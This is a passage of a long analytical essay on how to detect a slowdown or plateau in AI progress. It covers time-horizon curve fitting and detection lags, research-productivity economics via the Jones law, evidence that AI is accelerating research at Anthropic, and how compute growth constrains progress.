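Epoch designed this study to look for acceleration, and it would need changes to look for a plateau. The five steepening curves cannot bend downwards. A slowdown could have shown up only in the line with a bend or in the pair of lines, and none of the eight levels off towards a ceiling. Anyone who measures the pace of progress across a one-off jump will get a number that is too high, and will then mistake the return to the ordinary slope for a slowdown.

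Ho and colleagues measured the detection lag in a simulation. They generated benchmark scores for a frontier that suddenly began to improve twice as fast, then checked how long it took to detect the change by fitting a line with one bend. With moderate noise, it took two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the lag. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

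The method's lag was three months, compared with the Council's six years, but it achieved this by raising many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. Suppose a plateau detector had the same 38% false alarm rate and never missed a real plateau, and the chance of a plateau beforehand was 10%. After an alarm, the chance of a plateau would be only about 23%. The method also narrowly missed the real acceleration of 2024. It found a break in April of that year, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, but Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at 2.

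Slowdowns are probably harder to detect than accelerations because analysts often use only models that set a new record, and a slowdown produces fewer of them. A complete stop would add no new data points. Epoch avoids this problem in one version of its data by carrying the best score forward each day, so that a period without records appears as a flat line.

In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic and concluded, according to Mowshowitz, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. Even a year after the supposed break and with access to unreleased models, METR could tell that progress had sped up but not precisely by how much.

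### The curve that put the turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most direct statistical case for a plateau. METR had argued that time horizons showed no sign of slowing. Ge and colleagues took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic S-curve (also called a sigmoid):

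horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (date − turning point)))

The number of minutes the horizon gains each month rises until the turning point, or inflection, and then falls. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Ge and colleagues do not report a ceiling in hours, but we can estimate one because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. METR estimated 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the leading models before and after the turning point (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those estimates imply a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

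The formula shows why early data barely constrain a ceiling. Well before the turning point, the formula is almost the same as

horizon ≈ ceiling × e^(−k × turning point) × e^(k × date).

In the early part of the curve, the ceiling and the turning point appear only as a product, so doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later hardly changes that part.

Ge and colleagues would answer that their data were no longer early because the curve had visibly begun to bend, but the bend depended on how they measured errors. They minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises them on a logarithmic scale. In minutes, a 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds more error than a fivefold miss on GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, so a handful of recent models determined almost the whole shape of the curve. The curve's root-mean-square error against the estimates was only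 about 5 minutes, while METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone ran from 75 to 350 minutes. The curve was therefore partly fitting noise, since it matched the estimates much more closely than they matched the true horizons.

Later models went well past the implied ceiling. The first, Claude Opus 4.5, is not among the 15 models, though METR had added it to its public list in December 2025. Its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was too uncertain to be conclusive. Opus 4.6 was better evidence. METR published its result on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, and Cotra gave the horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which by itself raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The same adjustment would raise the ceiling to between five and six hours. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is close to that adjusted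 ceiling, but the central estimate is about twice as high. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer tasks.

The paper also contains a second and more interesting model, which this evidence does not refute so quickly:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues model base capability and reasoning as separate S-curves. They estimated that base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning sustained the overall trend after pretraining began to level off, and sustaining it again would require another breakthrough of the same size. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

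This model has not done well either. If horizons had doubled every seven months from the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as in METR's original long-run trend, they would have reached five or six hours by July 2026. The reasoning curve can at most double after its turning point, so the model's ceiling is very roughly 10 or 11 hours if base capability had little room left to grow. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The acceleration in pretraining during 2026 is also evidence that base capability was not close to its limit.

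Ge and colleagues said that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were and were not offering a rigorous forecast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports that narrower point. It fitted four shapes to METR's task results, including one that levels off, and all four fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts. Horizons would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and could get there as early as July 2028 with a curve that steepens. So a good fit to past horizons is weak evidence for any particular future, including a continued exponential.

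### How long a slowdown in time horizons could stay hidden

Suppose horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, and the doubling time suddenly lengthens to 7 months. METR then measures the horizon of one new model, and the top of the 95% confidence interval is 11 times the bottom. How long must the slowdown have lasted before this model is clearly below the old trend?

It is easiest to count in doublings.

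1. A factor of 11 is about 3.46 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so one standard error is 0.88 doublings.
2. A common threshold for a clear difference is two standard errors, or 1.77 doublings. The new model's horizon must therefore be about 3.4 times shorter than the trend predicts.
3. The old pace was 0.278 doublings a month and the new pace is 0.143, so the model falls behind the trend by 0.135 doublings each month.
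4. Dividing 1.77 by 0.135 gives about 13 months.

A complete stop opens the gap at the full 0.278 doublings a month and takes about 6 months to appear. The general formula is

detection lag = 2 × standard error ÷ (old pace − new pace).

The factor of 11 matches the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was slightly wider, at a factor of 12. These intervals are unusually wide because both models passed nearly all of METR's tasks. METR (2026) described its error bars as historically about a factor of 2 in each direction, or a factor of 4 overall. Adding new long tasks should narrow the intervals towards that figure until models pass those tasks too.

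| Change from a doubling time of 3.6 months | Lag if the interval spans a factor of 11 | Lag if it spans a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 7 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| A quarter of the old pace (14.4 months) | 8 months | 5 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | 4 months |

The middle row is the borderline case for a plateau, so a fall large enough to count as one should become visible within a year. Confirming that the fall lasts for five years would take longer.

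These lags are somewhat optimistic. When the true gap is two standard errors, the measured gap has only an even chance of being at least that large. For about a five-in-six chance of detecting the change, the true gap must reach three standard errors, which lengthens the 13 months to about 20. METR's intervals also leave out some uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that they widen by 14% when the analysis allows for errors in the human completion times, which would add nearly two months.

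The example also assumes that progress is smooth apart from measurement error. If real progress comes in lumps, an unlucky year without a breakthrough can look like a change in the trend. This problem is severe in the productivity data, because a bad year permanently lowers the level from which later growth starts. In the Kalman-filter model, the noise accumulates along with the gap, so a shift the size of the 1973 slowdown would take about four years to reach two standard errors, even if economists knew the old trend and the date of the break.

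More models shorten the lag, but not in proportion to their number. Later models provide more evidence because the gap has had longer to grow. If the errors are independent, we can count the months from the break to each model's release, square each count, and add the squares. The total must reach about 13², or roughly 170. With one new model every two months, it is 4 + 16 + 36 + 64 = 120 after eight months and 220 after ten, so five models reduce the lag from 13 months to 10. One model a month reduces it to eight.

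In practice the errors are not independent. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its collection and seeing how much the result changes, so most of the uncertainty is about which tasks happened to be in the collection, and every model takes the same tasks. The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian note that the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of similar tasks, and that the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates or similar substitutes.

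How soon we can detect a break depends partly on how much error the models' estimates share. If the tasks make every model look better than it is by the same factor, that error cancels when we compare a new model with an old one. If old and new models share nine tenths of the variance in their errors, the standard error of the difference between two models is less than half that of one model alone, and the lag falls from 13 months to about 6. If they share none, the uncertainty about the old model adds to that about the new one, and the lag rises to about 18 months. METR says that error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller", so 13 months is a reasonable middle figure when intervals are this wide.

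Shared error is harmful when it affects only the newest models. The longest tasks make much difference only to these models' results, so if those tasks are flawed or have the wrong human times, the results for every recent model will be off in the same direction. This error looks exactly like a trend break, and testing more models does not remove it. If it makes up half the variance, the lag cannot fall below about nine months, however many models METR tests. Changing the tasks can also shift the trend itself. When METR updated its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 days, although the models had not changed.

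As of December 2026, time horizons show no visible slowdown. This is good evidence that progress had not slowed in early 2026, but it tells us little about the autumn. If progress had fallen to a quarter of its old pace on 1 December, the slowdown would probably not be visible in a single new model's result until about late April 2027 if the intervals are narrow, or mid-August if they are wide. METR also needs at least a week or two to test each model, and sometimes takes much longer to publish the result.

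## Measuring how much progress each unit of research buys

A trend test can show that progress has slowed, but not why. The next step is to compare progress with research input (people, computing power and money) to see whether the input has fallen or each unit of it is yielding less progress. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research input, and economists have measured it in fields with much longer records than AI.

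### Chips, crops and medicine

Many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For most of the fields they studied, they divided the yearly growth rate of an outcome, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working to improve it.

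Companies usually report how much they spend on research rather than how many researchers they employ, so Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average income of American men with a degree. The result is the number of people the budget could have hired at that income. The method converts spending on equipment into people at the same rate. It also makes some allowance for talent, since a weaker researcher should earn less and so add less to the total.

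Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is continuous growth of about 35% a year, which they treated as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over those years, the research effort of chip makers and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18, so research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. Depending on whose research is counted, the fall ranges from a factor of 8 on the narrowest industry-wide measure to 26 on the broadest. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

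The table covers nine outcomes. For crops, the input is research on improving seeds. For the three diseases, it is the number of published clinical trials, and progress means years of life saved. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Outcome and period | Rise in research input | Fall in research productivity | Pace of progress at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
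| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | Same (assumed) |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.4 times |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 1.3 times |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.8 times |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.5 times |
| New drugs approved, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 1.8 times |
| Cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | 2.9 times |
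| Breast cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 0.7 times |
| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | About the same |

Research productivity fell in all nine cases, but progress did not slow to less than a quarter of its starting rate in any of them, so none ended the period in a plateau as defined here. Falling research productivity is normal for a technology that is still advancing and is not, by itself, a sign of a plateau. However, the sample favours technologies that lasted, because Bloom and colleagues could study only fields with decades of data on both research and results.

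Research productivity can also recover. In drug development it had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then more than doubled in seven years. The direction of the trend can also depend on what counts as input. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and other crop protection to research on seeds, they found that research productivity in cotton had risen by 1.3% a year.

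Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Research effort had risen by a factor of 23, so most of the fall came from rising effort and only a little from slower growth. They studied the whole economy, where the gains from new technologies should show up, to test whether productivity falls within each technology but holds up overall because researchers keep moving to new ones. AI developers did something like this when they turned from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning.

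### The Jones law

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed an equation in 1995 that links progress to research input:

growth = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- **A** is the level of the technology, and growth is its proportional rate of increase per year.
- **I** is research input.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of the technology halves the growth that the same researchers can produce. If β is 0, improvements never get harder.
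- **λ** (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the input gives twice the growth. If it is less than 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work.

Suppose that input grows at a steady rate and so does the technology. Growth is then constant, so the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks each year at β times the growth rate of A, while I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of I. The two must cancel:

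β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of I

Rearranging gives the returns to research effort, r:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. For chips, it is roughly 5 (35 ÷ 6.8). For the US economy, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, divided average productivity growth of 1.41% a year by growth in research input of 5.15% a year to get 0.27.

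Research productivity fell at similar speeds in these two cases, by 6.8% a year for chips and 5.1% a year for the economy. Yet a doubling of research produced about five doublings of chip density and only about a quarter of a doubling of economic productivity. When progress is steady, research productivity falls at the rate that research input grows, so the value of r is a better guide to what the next doubling of research will produce.

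### When research input stops growing

If input stays constant, growth changes only because A^(−β) keeps shrinking. Writing g for growth and t for time, the growth rate itself declines at β × g a year:

dg/dt = −β × g²

Dividing both sides by g² and integrating gives 1/g = 1/g₀ + β × t, where g₀ is growth at the moment when input stops rising. Therefore

g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + β × g₀ × t)

Suppose a technology has been tripling every year, so g₀ is ln 3, or about 1.10, and suppose β is 1. After two years of constant input, the growth rate is 1.10 ÷ (1 + 2.20), or about 0.34, which is a gain of about ×1.4 a year. The growth rate keeps falling after that but never reaches zero.

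The next table compares this case with one in which input keeps tripling every year, with both λ and β equal to 1.

| Years | Yearly gain, input still tripling | Research productivity | Yearly gain, input constant | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×3 | 100% | ×3 | 100% |
| 1 | ×3 | 33% | ×1.7 | 48% |
| 2 | ×3 | 11% | ×1.4 | 31% |
| 3 | ×3 | 4% | ×1.3 | 23% |

Research productivity falls faster in the field that is advancing at full speed, so someone who looked only at productivity would worry about the wrong field.

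The formula also gives the time until growth has fallen to a quarter of its earlier rate, the threshold for a plateau. That happens when β × g₀ × t equals 3. If progress was steady before the freeze, β × g₀ equals λ times the earlier growth rate of input, so

years until growth falls to a quarter = 3 ÷ (λ × earlier growth rate of input)

With λ equal to 1, chip progress would have taken about 44 years to fade that far, because research input had been growing by only 6.8% a year. In a field whose input had been tripling every year, it would take 2.7 years. A freeze therefore does the most harm to fields that have depended on rapid growth in research input, such as AI. If input growth instead halves permanently, progress eventually settles at half its old rate rather than reaching a plateau.

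A ceiling behaves differently, because growth fails even though input is still rising. A chart can separate the two. Solving the Jones law for input that changes over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + β × θ × (running total of I^λ)

When λ is 1, the running total is all the research done so far. Once the technology is far above its starting level A₀, plotting A against total research on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line with a slope of 1 ÷ β. If research input stops growing, the field moves along the line more slowly but stays on it. If the technology is approaching a ceiling, the line flattens. An exhausted method also flattens the line until researchers find a replacement, so readers cannot tell from the chart whether the cause is an exhausted method or a true limit.

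### How well the data can pin this down

The speed of the fade depends on λ, which is hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to 66 yearly changes in US productivity. They estimated r at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 as long as λ is positive. Their separate estimates of β (5.4, standard error 2.5) and λ (1.3, standard error 0.8) were much less precise. Input and output had risen together so steadily that the 66 observations were only about as useful as three for separating β from λ.

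This uncertainty matters most when predicting the effect of a freeze in research input. If US research input had been growing by 5.15% a year before the freeze, values of λ within one standard error of the estimate imply that growth would take anywhere from 27 to 114 years to fall to a quarter of its initial rate. The data were also compatible with λ equal to 0, in which case research would have no effect on growth. Few people believe that, but Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks research drives US productivity must have reasons from outside this dataset. The steadier a field's past growth, the harder it is to predict from its record what would happen if research input stopped growing.

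Software is closer to AI, and its output is easier to define. It is the reduction in computing power needed to reach the same performance. One of Erdil and colleagues' case studies is Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved in small steps since 2013. The researchers counted every gain of about 99 chess rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Progress jumped in 2020, when developers added a neural network, so a smooth version of the Jones law does not fit well and the model has to allow for sudden leaps. Several other kinds of software had too few observations for standard methods, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian methods, whose results depend more on the researchers' assumptions.

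Choosing the input is also hard. The relevant researchers might be those working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group can grow much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth means a lower estimate of r. Computing power is also an input, since programmers with more of it can test more ideas. Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the application, because a new algorithm may save a lot of computing in large applications and very little in small ones.

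Ekerdt and Wu raise a similar problem with the original study in a 2023 paper that Erdil and colleagues cite. They argue that dividing spending by wages may not correct for the lower ability of the last researchers hired. If so, effective input grew less than it seemed to, and productivity fell less. Bloom and colleagues had considered waste and duplication among researchers, and argued that even halving the growth rate of research effort, which they called extreme, would leave the decline in place. For chips, this turns an 18-fold rise in research effort into a rise of about 4-fold. An adjustment for ability would have to be larger than this to remove the decline.

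Guzey and colleagues (2021) objected that the results depend too heavily on the choice of input, especially for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues think their own failure to find a clear statistical link between research and US productivity strengthens this objection. The size of the decline for chips does depend on the input, ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold, but Bloom and colleagues found a decline on every measure of chip research they tried. For recognising a plateau, the exact size also matters less than whether the relationship between input and progress has suddenly changed.

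### AI as a research input

AI now does some of the research work that improves it. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

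METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

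To apply the Jones law, we need a quantity that grows exponentially when research input does. The ECI has tended to rise by a steady number of points a year, so it behaves like the logarithm of such a quantity. Gaining ECI points 1.9 times as fast therefore corresponds to a growth rate 1.9 times as high in that quantity.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The size of the acceleration surprised several forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

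Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, halfway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

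### How much extra research the doubling took

METR's figure of 1.9 measures progress. To calculate research productivity from it, we also need to know how much research Anthropic put in. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this by working backwards from the result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

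1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better algorithms, and the two growth rates add together. If training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must therefore become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
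2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. After several months at the new pace, Cotra puts it at about 10 times the labour Anthropic would have had without AI. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

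On these figures, progress at Anthropic doubled while labour rose tenfold, so progress per unit of labour, the usual measure of research productivity, fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. This happened during the company's fastest year of progress on record.

Other evidence suggests a smaller rise in labour. In a paper on AI that helps to build its successors, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If coding used to be half of a researcher's job and the other half did not speed up, then by the same square-root rule, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research. Progress per unit of labour would then have fallen by less than a third. Some of the difference from Cotra's estimate may be real growth between spring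 and autumn, but most of it is due to uncertainty about the labour figure. Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty with chess.

Computing power is an input as well, and METR ruled out only the part of it used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

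algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If Anthropic increased labour and compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 44%.

This estimate assumes that extra computing power cost no more per unit than before. If it became more expensive as Anthropic bought more, the company would have bought less, and AI labour's share of the credit would be larger. According to an automated summary, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), that share reaches 80% on Tadepalli's numbers only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli inferred the increase in experimental compute from what a sensible company would do, so figures for Anthropic's actual spending on experiments could settle the question.

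The effect of a compute shortage depends on where the speed-up came from. If nearly all of it came from AI labour, progress could stay fast for a while with the computing power Anthropic already has. If nearly half came from extra experiments, a shortage would slow progress quickly.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra's third step follows from the Jones law. A one-off increase in research input speeds up progress only temporarily, and sustaining a faster pace requires input to grow faster permanently. Suppose λ is 1 and input has been tripling every year. If AI suddenly doubles input, which then goes back to tripling every year, progress immediately becomes twice as fast as before, but one year later it is only 1.2 times as fast.

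The pace would have fallen by 40% in a year, but this would not be a plateau, because progress would still be faster than before AI began to help. Whether a later slowdown counts as a plateau also depends on the baseline year. For example, a quarter of Anthropic's 2026 pace is about half its pace in 2024 and 2025.

AI's contribution need not be a one-off, however, because better models can do more research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. A small change to the Jones law shows when this loop speeds up. Suppose that computing power is fixed and that total research input rises in proportion to A^s, where s measures how strongly better models add to research. Then

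growth = θ × A^(λ × s − β)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r × s is greater than 1, or equivalently if λ × s is greater than β. If r × s is less than 1, growth fades even when AI does all the research. Two of Davidson's stages, from models to labour and from labour to total effort, together determine s. The stage from effort to better models determines r.

Davidson became much more optimistic about the strength of the link from better models to labour, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large rise in useful work. Davidson's view of the link from labour to total effort changed less. A doubling of pace without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that experiments are a bottleneck, but they could still become one later. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in very large training runs, which would slow progress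 if those runs stopped growing. On the final link, Davidson saw a little evidence that effort produces more progress than expected, because reinforcement learning had made some gains easier.

Davidson also argues that anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to raise their estimate for at least one of the three stages. Tadepalli's argument suggests that they may not have to. If a large part of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra experimental compute, that part is weak evidence of how the loop would behave with computing power held fixed. The evidence from Anthropic is therefore stronger on how much AI now contributes to research than on whether that contribution can keep growing without more hardware.

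### Public records of algorithmic progress

If AI is making algorithmic research much faster, public records might show it. Human Progress quotes the conclusions of an August 2026 METR note that collected all the data METR could find. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but discovery of optimisations, meaning ways to do the same computation with fewer resources, had not accelerated dramatically.

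The evidence on optimisation came from seven problems with long public records, including the chess engine Stockfish, file compression, matrix multiplication and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Language models had contributed to two of these records. None of the seven showed a clear change of slope.

This counts somewhat against a large general speed-up in algorithmic research, but it does not contradict METR's later findings at Anthropic, because AI companies might be making discoveries that they do not publish, a possibility raised in the note. The public records also do not show how much research went into these problems. If people used AI to make many more attempts, a steady slope means that each attempt is producing less progress. The same slope could mean that each remaining hour of research is producing more, if the best researchers had moved on to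 other work.

Better data on research inputs would help more than another series of results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI research companies have really automated, and propose measures that would. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish the share of research done by AI, how they allocate computing power, and a measure of how well people oversee AI agents. Separate figures for training and experiments would be especially useful, because the disagreement over METR's 80% depends on them.

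With several years of such figures, an analyst could predict the pace of progress from the growth in research input and compare the prediction with what developers achieve. If progress slows as much as predicted, research input is enough to explain the slowdown. Only progress slower than predicted would suggest that the field has exhausted a method or is approaching a limit.

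## Checking whether compute, data, power or money has run short

A slowdown caused by a shortage of a research input can last months or years, depending on the input. Developers can soon make up for a late delivery of chips, but a new power line takes years to build, and investors who have lost money may not come back.

An input can explain a slowdown in AI progress only if its growth slowed first, because developers need time to turn chips into experiments, experiments into better methods, and methods into a finished model. The input's growth matters more than its level, so a field that has relied on computing power, or compute, quadrupling every year is already running short when compute only doubles.

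If growth in an input has slowed, an analyst has to estimate how much progress depends on that input. If compute growth fell by a tenth and progress fell by half, compute explains little of the slowdown. Whether the input can recover depends on why its growth slowed. Prices help show why, if the analyst also knows how much developers are buying.

| Price of the input | Growth in purchases | Likely cause |
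|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady or faster | Demand has outrun supply, but developers still get more each year |
| Rising | Slowing | A shortage that can hold back research |
| Falling | Slowing | Lost funding or deliberate restraint |

### How time horizons depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what happens to time horizons when compute grows more slowly. A horizon in this model depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the Jones law, with compute for experiments as the only research input. The number of researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. These assumptions give

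growth in horizon = s × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute),

where s is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute and r is the returns to research effort. The growth rates are logarithmic, so going from quadrupling every year to doubling every year counts as a fall of half.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that both kinds of compute grow at the same rate. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, that can happen only if s is constant. The growth rate of horizons is then proportional to that of total research compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

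This inference is unreliable because any two things that grow steadily look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Developers train the models in a family with nearly the same methods, so differences in horizon should come mainly from compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

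On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained every Llama model on the same text, which was too little for the largest one. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The estimate of s was 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

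Two families are a small sample, and Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones is another reason for caution. It means a slightly better model can cross much of that range, which makes compute look more productive than it will be at longer horizons. When Whitfill and colleagues let s decline as compute grew, the curve fitted slightly better and the forecast delays became much longer.

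By the rule of proportion, if compute had been growing 3.5-fold a year, a plateau would require its growth to fall below about 1.37-fold a year and stay there for five years. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so constant spending would buy about 1.43 times as much each year as the year before. On these numbers, progress would stay just above the threshold for a plateau if spending were frozen and fall below it if spending were cut lastingly.

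### Month-long tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because easier ones arrive before compute growth slows. If s declines, even the milestone for week-long tasks arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

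Later measurements have made the 2033 date obsolete. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and the old pace of one doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 10 hours by November 2026. Cotra started from the higher horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated that the long-run trend would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours in November 2026, although on a newer set of tasks.

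A working month is about 170 hours, which is 2.7 doublings above 27 hours. Public models would reach it around September 2027 at METR's latest pace, or in mid-2028 if the pace immediately slowed to one doubling every seven months. They would reach it in 2033 only if each doubling took more than two years from now on. The expected delay from a compute slowdown also shrinks, because a slowdown in 2028 would not affect a milestone reached in 2027.

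Reliable performance on real work is much further off. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate is about 12 minutes, which would have to double almost ten times to reach a month. Even at one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take until the second half of 2029, so a slowdown in compute from 2028 could still cause a long delay.

The faster growth also casts doubt on the rule of proportion. Horizons have been growing about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, so under that rule compute growth should have risen from about 3.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. But according to a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Experimental compute may have grown faster than training compute, but the model leaves out research labour, which METR considers the main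 cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of their formula that includes labour. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than in the version without labour. But AI can expand the effective workforce much faster than hiring can. If it made labour grow as fast as compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a third under the same formula.

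### Chips and power in 2026

In spring 2026, Todd reported that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, the first sharp increase after years of decline. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, also reports higher prices for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres, alongside a sharp rise in data-centre investment. This matches the first row of the table above, because demand outran supply while developers kept getting more compute.

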